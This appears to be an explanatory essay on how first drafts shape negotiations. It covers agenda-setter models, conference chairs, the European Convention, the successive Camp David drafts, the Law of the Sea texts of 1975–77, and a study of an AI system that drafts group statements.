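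When a text is easier to amend, fewer drafts can survive unchanged. If two of the three states can change the text, only 50 is stable. Conferences can also set a threshold between a simple majority and full consent, as the Law of the Sea conference did when it required broad support for revisions. The more support a change needs, the further a first text can be from what most delegates want and still survive.

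A drafter who wants everyone to join the treaty still has to stay between 30 and 40, so the standing text gives the drafter no more than the unanimity model did. It also creates a new danger, because a drafter who aims too high may end up with a text that is safe from amendment but useless as an agreement.

### The cost of proposing changes

Romer and Rosenthal traced the setter's power to barriers that keep others from formulating alternatives. Such barriers need not be formal prohibitions. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that their model would also fit California ballot initiatives, where anyone may propose a law but doing so is expensive. Lupia (1992) later included the cost of getting onto the ballot in a model of agenda setting.

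In the three-state example, amendment by majority produced 50 whoever drafted. But if only Midland has the staff to prepare an amendment, and the burden of preparing one is as bad for it as an outcome 12 points from its ideal, it will leave alone any draft between 38 and 62. Highland can therefore write 62 and Lowland 38, so the choice of drafter again changes the result, by 24 points. If the burden is equivalent to 30 points, Midland never amends, and the results return to 80 and 30. A conference that allows amendments but makes them burdensome enough is in effect offering its members a text to take or leave.

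To propose an amendment, a delegation must draft legal text, get clearance from the capital and call in favours to find supporters. In larger groups, an amendment may go unproposed even when many governments would benefit. Suppose forty governments would each gain five points from the same amendment, but whichever one prepared it would lose 12 points in doing so. Together they would gain 200 points, but none has reason to act alone. Coalitions exist partly to share this work, so a state that belongs to an active one is less exposed to another party's draft.

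### Chairs as proposers

The chair of a conference often writes its negotiating text. Tallberg explains why governments give the chair so much control. With many parties and many issues, delegates produce more proposals than they can discuss. They also hide what they would accept, because revealing it invites others to push them to that limit, and so they can miss a deal that would suit everyone. Governments respond by letting the chair run the agenda, hear each delegation in confidence and write a single text to replace the competing ones.

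The same powers let a chair favour its own side. Suppose Lowland tells the conference that its limit is 32 but admits to the chair that it would accept 40. A chair from Highland can write 40, knowing that it will pass, while a chair from Lowland can write 30. Tallberg predicts that chairs will have less room to do this under unanimity than under majority voting. In the three-state example, the chair could choose between 30 and 40 under unanimity, and between 30 and 80 under majority voting.

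Governments can limit a chair's opportunities through the design of the office. If the chair rotates, each government may tolerate some bias because its own turn will come. If governments elect a chair from among themselves, they can choose a country with moderate or weak views on the subject. An official from an international organisation is unlikely to favour one state consistently, but will tend to promote the organisation's own ideals. Tallberg also sets out a rival account from sociology, in which chairs try to be impartial because people expect it of them, and their influence comes from trust.

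A chair who keeps revising a text might gain more than one who proposes only once. In the model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), each proposal that passes becomes the default for the next vote. Even with far-sighted voters, the agenda setter ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever the first default was. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), calculates that when the issue is how to divide a fixed sum, this takes at most three rounds for any majority requirement up to two-thirds, and ten for a 90% requirement. The result doesn't extend to unanimity, so a chair who needs consensus has no such guarantee.

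Most of the evidence from real chairs comes from the European Union. Tallberg (2009) reports that governments holding its rotating Presidency made negotiations more efficient and changed how the gains from agreement were divided, but asks how far the EU resembles other negotiations. Blavoukos and Bourantonis likewise conclude that a chair can strongly influence outcomes, but only if its initiatives have political support, and only within limits set by its mandate and the decision rules.

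The European Convention of 2002–03 shows how a chair can enlarge a modest mandate. European governments set it up to prepare reform of the EU's treaties. Its members came from national parliaments, the European Parliament, governments and the European Commission. A steering group called the Praesidium, chaired by the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was supposed to supply "an initial working basis". In *The Accoucheurs of the Constitutional Treaty*, Kleine (2005) traces how the group came to do much more.

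The mandate allowed the Convention to finish with a list of options, showing how much support each had. Giscard pressed for a single text instead, reasoning that governments would find an agreed text harder to change. He also resisted votes. Members were to decide by consensus, but nobody defined the word, so the Praesidium was left to judge when they had reached it. In July 2002 some members asked the Commission to draft a constitutional treaty by October. The Praesidium unanimously turned them down, and that October it published its own outline, soon known as the "Skeleton".

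From February 2003 the Praesidium issued draft articles and gave members less than a week to propose amendments. By mid-May they had submitted nearly 3,000. Filing an amendment was evidently easy, but influencing the text with one was much harder. The proposals conflicted so much that the secretariat could treat opposing ones as cancelling out and concentrate on majority positions and on amendments with many signatures. Members who wanted influence had to move towards the mainstream, and Kleine argues that only the Praesidium and its secretariat could see clearly where that was. Late in the process, Giscard gained a similar advantage within the Praesidium by putting together packages that the other members voted on as a whole.

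The chair's control had limits. In April 2003 Giscard gave the press his own plan for the EU's institutions when he showed it to the Praesidium. His colleagues were furious and cut it back within a day, although some contested ideas survived. Kleine does not test whether the Praesidium caused the outcome, and a body that follows majority positions may record agreement as much as create it. The case for its influence is stronger for the form of the result, one constitutional text instead of a menu of options, than for the content of individual articles. Governments signed a treaty based on that text in 2004, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

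## The single negotiating text and its use at Camp David

A mediator who keeps a single negotiating text asks the parties to criticize it rather than propose amendments. Members of the European Convention, by contrast, could file amendments, and they filed nearly 3,000.

### The procedure

With a mediator between Northland and Southland, the river talks would go like this:

1. The mediator asks each side what it needs and why. Southland says its farmers need time to move cattle off the flood plain. Northland says its engineers can't foresee a storm two weeks ahead.
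2. The mediator writes a draft that tries to serve both interests, calls it a draft and asks nobody to accept it.
3. Each side explains which of its needs the draft fails to meet.
4. The mediator rewrites the text in response.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the mediator can find nothing more to improve.
6. The mediator asks each side to accept the whole text or leave without a treaty.

Wagner describes much the same sequence and contrasts it with ordinary bargaining, in which the sides start at two extremes and look for a point between them. A delegation gives up less by criticizing a draft than by making a concession. If Southland offers to accept ten days' notice, Northland will treat ten as the new starting point, whereas Southland offers nothing if it only complains that eight days would drown its cattle. Each government also makes only one decision, at the end, when it can see everything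 it would get in return.

Wagner would have a third party draft the text, because the sides need to believe that it isn't slanted. The best time to start is after they have explained their interests but before they have become attached to their own proposals, though the procedure can also break a stalemate. But the sides may turn to the details of a final text too soon, the mediator may not know how much to include, and somebody will probably have to end the revisions with an ultimatum.

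### Sohn, Fisher and an older practice

Accounts of the method's origin credit two Harvard law professors. Simmons calls Fisher its creator in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, drawing on Fisher's writings and on interviews with colleagues. Wagner attributes it to Louis Sohn, as quoted in *Getting to Yes* (1981), the popular handbook by Fisher and William Ury. Both attributions could be right if Sohn, an international lawyer who worked on the Law of the Sea negotiations, supplied the idea and Fisher turned it into a method others could learn.

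Negotiators had used a similar method in the early 1970s, when Eastern and Western countries were founding the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Several rough proposals for its charter were in circulation, and the British scientist Solly Zuckerman combined them into one working text that left many points open.

Fisher's connection with Camp David is harder to establish. *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits his advice with helping to bring about the accords, and Simmons presents the summit as an application of his method. Both accounts depend partly on people who admired him. Carter's team may have learned the method from Fisher, but a mediator facing two leaders who could hardly bear to negotiate in the same room might also have thought of it independently.

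### Joint gains and unequal shares

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), analysed the use of a single negotiating text as a search for joint gains, which are changes that help at least one side and hurt neither.

Suppose the best possible river treaties are worth 100 points to the two sides together. The mediator's first text is worth 50 to Northland and 20 to Southland, written (50, 20), which leaves 30 points of joint gain unused. If each side blocks any revision that makes it worse off, Northland can't fall below 50 or Southland below 20. When no joint gain remains, the treaty must lie between (50, 50), where Southland gets all 30 points, and (80, 20), where Northland does.

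Starting from (20, 50), the same rule leads to a treaty between (20, 80) and (50, 50). The procedure can turn either starting text into a treaty that neither side could improve for itself without making the other worse off. But Northland gets at least 50 points when talks start from the first text and at most 50 when they start from the second.

More generally, let the first text be worth a to Northland and b to Southland. If they split the unused points equally, then:

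Northland's final value = a + (100 − a − b) ÷ 2 = 50 + (a − b) ÷ 2

Southland's final value is 50 − (a − b) ÷ 2, so the gap between the two sides at the end is a − b, the same as at the start. Splitting the improvements equally preserves whatever lead the first text gave one side, even though the split looks fair.

| First text (Northland, Southland) | Unused points | Northland's possible final values | Result of an equal split |
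|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 20) | 30 | 50 to 80 | (65, 35) |
| (20, 50) | 30 | 20 to 50 | (35, 65) |
| (70, 28) | 2 | 70 to 72 | (71, 29) |
| (10, 5) | 85 | 10 to 95 | (52.5, 47.5) |

With equal splits, Northland gets 30 more points by starting from (50, 20) instead of (20, 50). The third text is the most dangerous for Southland because it is nearly efficient, so it will seem competent to everyone and leave almost nothing to negotiate. A rough sketch like the fourth leaves far more open, which is another reason to avoid detail too early.

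Outside options narrow these ranges. If Southland could get 30 points without a treaty, it would refuse (80, 20) at the last step, and Northland could get no more than 70. The mediator can also break the rule against losses, because neither side has accepted the first text and so neither is entitled to keep what it contains. A mediator who learns that one side will refuse the final text may have to take something from the other.

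Harri Ehtamo, Raimo Hämäläinen and colleagues turned the procedure into an algorithm for issues that can vary continuously, such as days of notice or sums of money. A mediator asks each party in which direction it would most like to move the current text, finds a direction that benefits everyone, moves the text that way, and asks again. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the parties' preferences, this process leads to a deal with no joint gains left. As in the example above, the deal reached depends on the starting text.

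In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Mark Klein, Peyman Faratin, Hiroki Sayama and Yaneer Bar-Yam used a computer simulation to study a harder case, in which the value of one clause depends on others. A mediator repeatedly proposed changes to a contract, and two parties accepted or rejected each one. Parties that accepted only improvements often got stuck on a mediocre contract. Their combined outcome was better when both accepted some changes that were worse for them early on, but a party that refused such changes could exploit one that accepted them.

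The river treaty shows how parties can get stuck when they vote on one clause at a time. Suppose a longer notice period would cost Northland 10 points and gain Southland 20, while a contribution to dam repairs would gain Northland 20 and cost Southland 10. Voting on each change separately, Northland would reject the first and Southland the second, even though the two together would gain each side 10 points. A mediator who rewrites the whole text can combine them, but only after learning what each side values.

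### Sadat's opening text

From 5 to 17 September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter hosted Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Israel had occupied the West Bank, Gaza and Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the war of 1967. UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted that November, called for Israeli withdrawal in exchange for peace, but Begin denied that this applied to the West Bank. William Quandt, the White House official responsible for Arab–Israeli affairs, attended the summit. In *Reflections on Camp David at 40* (2019), he recalls that Carter's staff expected Sadat to want some link between an Egyptian–Israeli peace and progress for the Palestinians, and Begin to resist one.

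The official record has large gaps. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit reports that no records have been found of the American team's internal discussions or of many of Carter's meetings with the two delegations. Historians rely heavily on diaries and memoirs. The main guide is a chronology by White House staff, which the department published, with extracts from those memoirs, as *Draft Summary of Meetings*.

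On the opening day, Carter told Sadat that he would hold back any American proposal until the two leaders had explored their differences. Sadat said that he already had a comprehensive proposal, and that good Egyptian proposals would make American ones unnecessary. He gave Carter the text the next morning. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, a diary of the summit, he also gave Carter a three-page memo of concessions that Egypt would accept and encouraged him to use them at the right moment.

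The proposal contained few concessions. As reproduced in *Camp David Negotiations* (1978), it called for Israel to withdraw from all the occupied territories, remove every settlement, pay compensation for war damage and for the resources it had exploited, and restore Arab sovereignty in East Jerusalem. The Palestinians would exercise self-determination after a transition of up to five years.

Carter warned Begin to expect a tough paper and not to overreact. When Sadat presented it that afternoon, Carter joked that Begin could save time by signing it. The next morning Begin went through it in front of the Americans, rejecting dozens of points, and said it read like a victor's terms to a defeated enemy. He wanted Sadat to withdraw the paper. Carter replied that everyone should be free to submit anything and that Begin could call it unacceptable instead, which Begin agreed to do. The three leaders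 met twice more that day, in sessions Carter described as very bitter. According to the chronology, they held no joint negotiating sessions after that.

### The American draft

On 8 September, Carter told each leader that the United States would write a proposal. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, drafted a text the next day. The Center for Israel Education reports that Alfred Atherton and other American diplomats drafted substantial portions of the accords from conversations held before the summit. Quandt (2016) uses the label "first American draft" for the 10 September version, the one that Israel saw.

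The Americans handed that version to the Israelis on the afternoon of 10 September. The two delegations argued over it from 9:30 p.m. until 3 a.m., and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance kept a master copy showing which Israeli changes the Americans had accepted. Sadat saw the text only later that morning, after the Americans had revised it in response to the Israeli comments. His delegation called it a retreat from earlier American positions and complained that it made no clear reference to withdrawal from Sinai. The 10 September version had said that Israel agreed to restore full Egyptian sovereignty there, so the overnight redrafting probably weakened the passage.

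The order in which the sides see a text can therefore matter. In the worked example, both sides criticise the same draft, but at Camp David, Egypt started from a text that already included Israeli corrections and had to ask for some of the original text to be restored.

The next round followed the procedure more closely. The Egyptians submitted written comments on 12 September. On the 13th, Carter spent almost eleven hours redrafting the text with Aharon Barak of Israel and Osama el-Baz of Egypt. Vance continued with them the next day. Egypt and Israel both proposed further changes on the 15th.

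Fisher and Ury's figure of 23 drafts in 13 days, which Wagner repeats, has become the standard description of the summit. Quandt remembers some twenty versions of the broad framework alone, which Carter had left mostly to his staff. The two counts may cover different sets of papers, but both imply a similar pace. Twenty versions between 9 and 17 September would be more than two a day.

### Carter's text on Sinai

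Carter spent most of his time on the agreement between Egypt and Israel. On 12 September, after studying maps of the region, he wrote a separate text on Sinai on a yellow pad in about half an hour. *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai Prepared by President Carter* set a goal of concluding a peace treaty within three months. It listed the issues the treaty would cover, including Egyptian sovereignty up to the border, civilian use of the airfields and free passage for ships. It also proposed limits on forces near the Suez Canal and the border.

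This time Sadat saw the text before the Israelis did. He read Carter's rough copy in a meeting of about 15 minutes and asked for only two changes, one to the width of a demilitarised zone and one to the timing.

Much of Carter's draft survived in the signed agreement. Both the draft and the signed version, as printed in Indiana University Press' *The Camp David Accords*, open with the same sentence, followed almost immediately by the same sentence applying all the principles of Resolution 242. Few of the summit's drafts survived as fully. But Carter had spent a week listening to both sides before he wrote it, so its survival may reflect how well he understood what they would accept.

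Carter's draft mentioned the withdrawal of "Israeli personnel" but not the hardest question, the Israeli settlements in Sinai. The transcription in *Framework for a Settlement in Sinai* shows that he also wrote that negotiations could begin without preconditions, then crossed the sentence out. Two days later Sadat told him that there were preconditions, and that the talks would decide when the settlers left, not whether they left.

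### The last three days

On 14 September, Sadat was still willing to sign the Sinai text without Begin, because it described his own position. By the next morning he had decided to go home. He told Vance that a text signed by Egypt and the United States alone would become the basis for further Egyptian compromises in any later negotiation. This couldn't happen in the worked example, where a side's value can't fall below its current level. Carter persuaded him to stay until Sunday, while Quandt prepared a speech announcing that the talks had failed.

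On 16 September, Carter offered Sadat a different way to handle the Sinai settlements. The accord would state both sides' positions and leave the decision to Israel. If Israel refused to remove the settlers, there would be no deal. That night Begin agreed to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, vote on removing them, which meant he could avoid ordering it himself. Quandt believes Begin knew the Knesset would approve the removal if peace depended on it. The next evening, Sadat accepted Begin's wording on the vote.

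The same late meeting produced the summit's best-known misunderstanding. Carter wanted Israel to stop building settlements in the West Bank for up to a year, so that Jordanians and Palestinians would have a reason to join the talks. Begin promised a written answer, which offered only a three-month pause while Egypt and Israel negotiated their treaty. Carter rejected the letter, but a dispute over Jerusalem then took everyone's attention, and he told Sadat that Begin had agreed to about a year. The leaders signed the accords at the White House on the evening of 17 September, and the next day Begin sent the same letter again.

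Quandt calls the failure to settle this point a serious mistake. A single text can prevent misunderstandings only about what it contains, and the parties had moved this promise out of the text and into a letter that only one of them wrote.

### Clauses across the drafts

The table follows the main disputes through Sadat's proposal, Saunders's internal draft, the version given to Israel a day later, and the final agreement. Saunders's draft is titled *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, and ibiblio reproduces the version given to Israel under the same title.

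| Issue | Sadat, 6 September | Saunders, 9 September | US draft, 10 September | Outcome, 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai | Israel withdraws to the international border | Israel "has proposed" restoring Egyptian sovereignty up to the border | Israel "has agreed to" restore it | Egyptian sovereignty restored |
| Sinai settlements | Removed | Treaty to set the timing of their withdrawal | Treaty to set the timing for forces, with settlements no longer mentioned | Knesset to vote on removing them |
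| West Bank borders | Lines of 1949 with "insubstantial alterations" | "Agreed modifications" to those lines | "Agreed minor modifications" | Talks based on Resolution 242, without naming withdrawal |
| Palestinian self-rule | Self-determination after at most five years | Elected government for at most five years, with popular consent to the final treaty | "Full autonomy" for at most five years, without the consent clause | A vaguer role for Palestinians in deciding their future |
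| West Bank settlements | Removed | No new ones and no expansion during the negotiations | "(Language to be inserted)" | Disputed letter about a temporary freeze |

Some of the largest changes came between 9 and 10 September, before either party had seen the American text. Saunders had written a settlement freeze into the draft, but by the next day a blank had replaced it. Vance had bracketed part of the clause, but it is unclear why the rest was removed, because there is no record of the internal discussion. The Americans may have expected Begin to reject the freeze. If so, they made the concession before negotiations on the text began, and a historian who compared only the first official draft with the signed accords would miss it.

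Saunders also drew on Sadat's draft, which listed eight measures to guarantee each state's security. He kept all eight, in the same order and with small changes. One required every party to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not joined, and to renounce nuclear weapons. Saunders copied it almost word for word, but the requirement was gone by the time Israel received the text.

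The Americans kept other Egyptian clauses in softened form. Sadat had demanded that Israel pay compensation. Saunders proposed a commission to hear claims by either side, and the version of 10 September said only that such commissions "may be established". Sadat's request that the Security Council endorse the peace treaties appeared in both American drafts and in the signed *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978), published by the United Nations. His three-month deadline for the treaties became a goal in the Sinai framework.

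Israel called Egypt's text unacceptable, but the text still supplied wording for the agreement. This gave Egypt little first-draft advantage, because the clauses that survived intact were mostly ones that Israel had little reason to fight. On the territorial questions, later drafts moved a long way from Sadat's demands.

The argument over territory taken in war ended similarly. Sadat's text and the American draft both quoted Resolution 242 on the "inadmissibility" of acquiring territory by war. Begin objected to the phrase at length on 12 September. The signed preamble endorses the resolution "in all its parts", which covers the phrase without quoting it. Sadat had used almost the same wording in the first article of his text.

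### Drafting, leverage and the result

Camp David is often cited as an example of how a neutral text can replace rival proposals. It shows that a mediator's draft can rescue talks that a party's draft has brought close to collapse. But Carter was also the most powerful person at the summit, and he used that power as well as the draft.

On the third day, Carter reminded both leaders how much peace mattered to American security. On 11 September he told the Israelis what the consequences of failure would be. While discussing the Sinai airfields on the 15th, the Americans repeated their commitment to Israel's security and their readiness to supply equipment. The next day Carter went through everything Sadat would gain from success and lose from failure. Large American aid packages to both countries followed the peace treaty of March 1979.

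Aid can lead a party to sign a text it would otherwise refuse. Suppose having no treaty is worth 30 points to Southland and the final text is worth 22. Southland will refuse, however skilfully the mediator has drafted. If the mediator's government adds aid worth 10 points, the text and the aid together are worth 32, and Southland will sign. An observer who saw only the drafts might credit the procedure for a result that the aid made possible.

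Carter also had private information that few mediators get. On the second day, Sadat had shown him Egypt's concessions. This helped Carter write a text that Egypt could accept, but it also meant that he knew how far Egypt would go while still guessing about Israel. According to Quandt, Sadat paid little attention to detail and trusted Carter to get him the best deal. Sadat's foreign minister, Mohamed Kamel, resigned in protest.

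The two agreements had different results. Egypt recovered Sinai under a text that Sadat saw first. The Israelis saw the West Bank text first, and Begin made no commitment to withdraw from that territory. Power explains this difference at least as well as any advantage from reading the text first. Egypt could offer Israel a peace treaty in exchange for Sinai, but it had much less to trade for the West Bank, and Begin preferred keeping the territory to any agreement that might lead him to give it up. Quandt thinks Carter could not have pushed him much further.

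Quandt now regrets the long effort on the broader framework. Its language, he writes, became almost incomprehensible because it had to hide how far apart the two sides were. He believes the Americans should have concentrated on the Egyptian–Israeli peace once it was clear Begin would not change his position. The Cairo Review's *Developing the Concept of Palestinian Autonomy* describes how the accords and the autonomy talks that followed still became the basis for Palestinian self-rule in the Oslo negotiations of the 1990s.

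### AI-written group statements

Carter's aid and pressure make it hard to judge what the single text achieved by itself. In a study published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar procedure with an AI mediator that could offer only drafts. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Participants first write their opinions on a political question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one language model then produces candidate statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly people will endorse them. Participants criticise the group statement, and the system revises it. As in the single-text procedure, the system collects views, drafts a text, invites criticism and redrafts.

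The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the AI's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The revised statements also incorporated criticism from minorities. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a clear but not overwhelming lead. The system used Chinchilla, a model far weaker than today's, so these results provide little evidence of how well a current system would draft.

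The experiment is good evidence that an AI can write a text that people with different opinions will endorse, but weaker evidence about treaties. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas Sadat and Begin had to defend their agreement at home. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding it as a deep personal belief. Participants also had less reason than a government does to exaggerate their objections. If Lowland can move the text by claiming a limit of 32 when its real limit is 40, an AI mediator faces the same problem as a human chair.

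A comparison with human mediators also does not show how much the first statement matters. Producing several candidates should make the result depend less on any single opening text, but the designers still decide how the system chooses among them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Palomo Hernández (2025) that the choice of training data, target and method for combining preferences builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe (2025) objects to the target itself, arguing that designing a system to maximise agreement may conflict with the free exchange of reasons Habermas had in mind.

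In later work, *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it lets AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Fish and colleagues (2025), as described in *Habermolt*, replace the single statement with a set of statements selected to represent the range of opinion proportionally. Such a set could help a treaty chair see where delegations stand, but the chair would still have to decide which wording to put in the draft.

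Another obstacle is that people may be unwilling to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Participants saw no AI-written statements, so the study did not test whether good drafts would have changed their minds.

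## The Law of the Sea texts, 1975 to 1994

Three committee chairs drafted for about 150 countries at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, whereas one mediator had drafted for two parties at Camp David. The chairs' texts grew into the treaty that still sets the rules for most uses of the oceans. Much of what they wrote about coastal waters in 1975 lasted. Their drafts on deep seabed mining contributed to the United States' refusal to join the treaty, and governments undid much of that part in a second agreement in 1994.

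### A conference without a draft

The 1958 conference on the law of the sea had worked from a draft by the International Law Commission. Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe, president of the later conference, recalled in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) that this draft had the status of a basic proposal, which stood unless the required majority rejected it. Governments did not ask the Commission for a draft this time. Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, explains that the struggle over the new rules was too political to leave to a legal body.

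A UN committee of 91 states prepared for the conference. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who later presided over the conference, complains in his UN lecture outline, *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, that the committee's meetings were open-ended. The committee produced a long list of issues and many competing texts. *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee* (Miles, 1977) lists eleven submissions from governments and groups of governments, in addition to a complete treaty on ocean space drafted by Malta.

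The conference's rules allowed a proposal to stay under negotiation for as long as its sponsor was willing to defend it. Delegates had agreed to make every effort to reach consensus, and not to vote on substance until a large majority had declared those efforts exhausted. They had also agreed to settle all the issues in one package.

At the first working session, in Caracas in 1974, the committee on coastal waters reduced its proposals to a paper on the "main trends", with a few alternatives on almost every issue. Its chair, Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, had gone further and written a single text. According to Miles, others persuaded him that the moment was wrong, and he kept it to himself.

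### The chairs' texts of May 1975

The next session, in Geneva in spring 1975, also moved slowly. Amerasinghe suggested that delegates negotiate in regional groups, but they rejected the idea. He then proposed that the chair of each main committee write a single text on that committee's subjects, and the conference agreed.

The chairs had no instructions about content. They could choose among the proposals or write their own text, according to a United Nations retrospective (2014). Paul Engo of Cameroon wrote 75 articles on the deep seabed. Reynaldo Galindo Pohl of El Salvador, who had taken over Aguilar's committee for the session, wrote 137 on coastal waters, straits and the high seas. Alexander Yankov of Bulgaria wrote 92 on pollution, research and technology. The three texts formed the Informal Single Negotiating Text. In July, Amerasinghe added a part on settling disputes.

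Delegates received the three texts on the last day of the session, so nobody debated them there. The texts officially committed no one. In *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, Stevenson and Oxman (1975), two members of the US delegation, describe them as the chairs' own judgement of where negotiations should start. But Stevenson and Oxman already thought it likely that many of the provisions would end up in the treaty.

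Krueger, Knight and colleagues (1976), American lawyers and scholars who advised their government on the talks, noted in *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* that first drafts "tend to take on a life of their own". Delegates turn to fine points of wording and contradictions between clauses, and begin to treat the rest as agreed unless someone objects strongly. Major changes become harder each year. The group expected the industrial countries to object strongly to Engo's text, but expected no comparable attack on the other two. Both forecasts were broadly right.

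The three chairs had used their freedom differently. Galindo Pohl drew heavily on drafts that informal groups had already negotiated, and Yankov included several articles that his working groups had settled. Engo's committee had agreed on much less.

### Coastal rights in the economic zone

The exclusive economic zone is a belt of sea reaching 200 nautical miles from the coast. Within it the coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources, while foreign ships and aircraft keep their freedom to pass. The idea was new and affected perhaps 40% of the sea.

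Much of the bargaining over the exclusive economic zone took place outside the official committees. Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister, chaired a private group of heads of delegation from about 40 countries, who attended in a personal capacity. They worked on the zone in Caracas, in Geneva and between the sessions, and circulated the sixth revision of their draft on 16 April 1975. Three weeks later Galindo Pohl adapted it for his own text. The table compares the two versions of the central article, as Stevenson and Oxman reproduce them, with Article 56 of the 1982 Convention.

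| Coastal state's power over | Evensen Group, April 1975 | Chair's text, May 1975 | Convention, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, oil and minerals | Sovereign rights | Sovereign rights | Sovereign rights |
| Energy from water, currents and winds | Jurisdiction | Exclusive jurisdiction | Sovereign rights |
| Scientific research | Jurisdiction "as provided for in this Convention" | Exclusive jurisdiction | Jurisdiction as other articles provide |
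| Marine environment | Jurisdiction "as provided for in this Convention" | Jurisdiction | Jurisdiction as other articles provide |
| Artificial islands and installations | Jurisdiction "as provided for in this Convention" | Exclusive rights and jurisdiction | Jurisdiction as other articles provide |

The phrase "as provided for in this Convention" made the article only a reference to other chapters, where negotiators were still arguing about how far coastal states' powers should extend. Without the phrase, the article seemed to grant those powers outright. Stevenson and Oxman objected that Galindo Pohl had prejudged questions that belonged to another committee.

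His omission did not last. In the final days of the 1977 session, some of the delegations most interested in the zone worked out a new set of articles. Aguilar, who was again chair of the committee, thought they were a better basis for talks than his own revised text of 1976, though not a negotiated solution. He put them into the composite text of July 1977, which joined all the parts in one document. The final treaty contains a slightly longer form of the limiting phrase. Where the chair had departed from the informal group's wording, the group's version was usually adopted.

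Other wording from 1975 stayed the same. Article 48 of Galindo Pohl's text gave the coastal state the exclusive right to build and authorise three kinds of structure: artificial islands, installations with an economic purpose, and any others that "may interfere" with its rights. Article 60 of the Convention repeats the passage word for word, apart from a renumbered cross-reference. Before Galindo Pohl wrote his text, the Evensen Group and others had argued at length over whether coastal states should control installations unrelated to resources, and the third category was an attempt at compromise. A study of text survival would record a perfect match with the 1975 draft, even though the compromise was largely older than the draft.

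Galindo Pohl's text required the coastal state's consent for any research in its zone. Countries with large research fleets would have preferred to remove this requirement, but they only managed to weaken it. By 1977 research still needed consent, but coastal states had to grant it for peaceful projects unless one of several listed grounds applied, and researchers could start work if the coastal state failed to reply in time.

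The rules on straits survived even better. Extending the territorial sea from three nautical miles to 12 would bring many international straits entirely under coastal sovereignty. Gibraltar, for example, is only eight miles wide (Kikugawa (1999), *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation*). A group of moderate states led by Fiji and the United Kingdom drafted a right of "transit passage", which Galindo Pohl drew on. The United States had made free transit a condition of accepting the 12-mile limit, a position its chief negotiator restated as late as 1978 (Richardson (1978), *United States Interests and the Law of the Sea*). A chair who left transit out would have lost the support of the largest naval powers, so the survival of transit passage is poor evidence that he had much choice about what to include.

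Governments also began to use the draft before it was law. By April 1977, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)139* (1977), most countries that had extended their waters unilaterally were linking their claims to the "law emerging" from this committee. Each new claim made the zone harder to negotiate away. It also weakened the bargaining position of landlocked states, because their neighbours would keep the fish even if the talks collapsed.

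### Deep seabed mining in 1975 and 1976

The seabed beyond national limits holds manganese nodules, lumps of ore containing nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had declared the area and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". The Group of 77, a bloc that by then had over 100 developing countries, wanted an international Authority to do the mining itself. The industrial countries, whose companies were developing the technology, wanted the Authority only to register and license miners.

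An informal paper from Caracas, reprinted by Miles, would have had the Authority conduct all mining directly but let it confer tasks on others "if it considers it appropriate". Engo used the same formula in Article 22 of the 1975 text. No company could rely on such a clause when deciding whether to invest. Stevenson and Oxman called Article 22 the article most critical to progress.

Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who chaired Engo's working group, had produced a different text by revising his own draft after intensive private consultations. Stevenson and Oxman say that he finished after the deadline, so his revision circulated among delegates without becoming part of the official text. Krueger and colleagues, including Stevenson, add that Engo extensively rewrote Pinto's work and moved it closer to the Group of 77's position. Both accounts may be true if Engo had only Pinto's earlier draft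 and rewrote that.

The two versions give a rare measure of what a choice of drafter can change. Engo proposed a Council of 36 states to supervise mining. Six seats would go to countries with major investments or technology or to large importers of the minerals, and important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes plus one. Pinto reserved nine seats for developed countries and required three-quarters. Assume that Pinto's Council was the same size and that everybody votes:

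Engo: 36 × 2/3 + 1 = 25 votes to decide, so 12 can block

Pinto: 36 × 3/4 = 27 votes to decide, so 10 can block

Engo's six members would have needed six allies to stop a decision. Pinto's nine would have needed one.

Earlier in the session Pinto had also drafted a "parallel" system, with some areas for states and their companies and others for the Authority. The Group of 77 rejected it, and he took it out. Its omission from the 1975 text delayed the system by about a year. In 1976 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, proposed a version in which the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, would receive as many sites as private miners. He also promised the Enterprise money and technology.

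The chairs issued revised texts in May 1976, again on their own judgement. Engo's committee then spent nearly all of the summer session on the question of who could mine, but did not settle it.

### Engo's changes of July 1977

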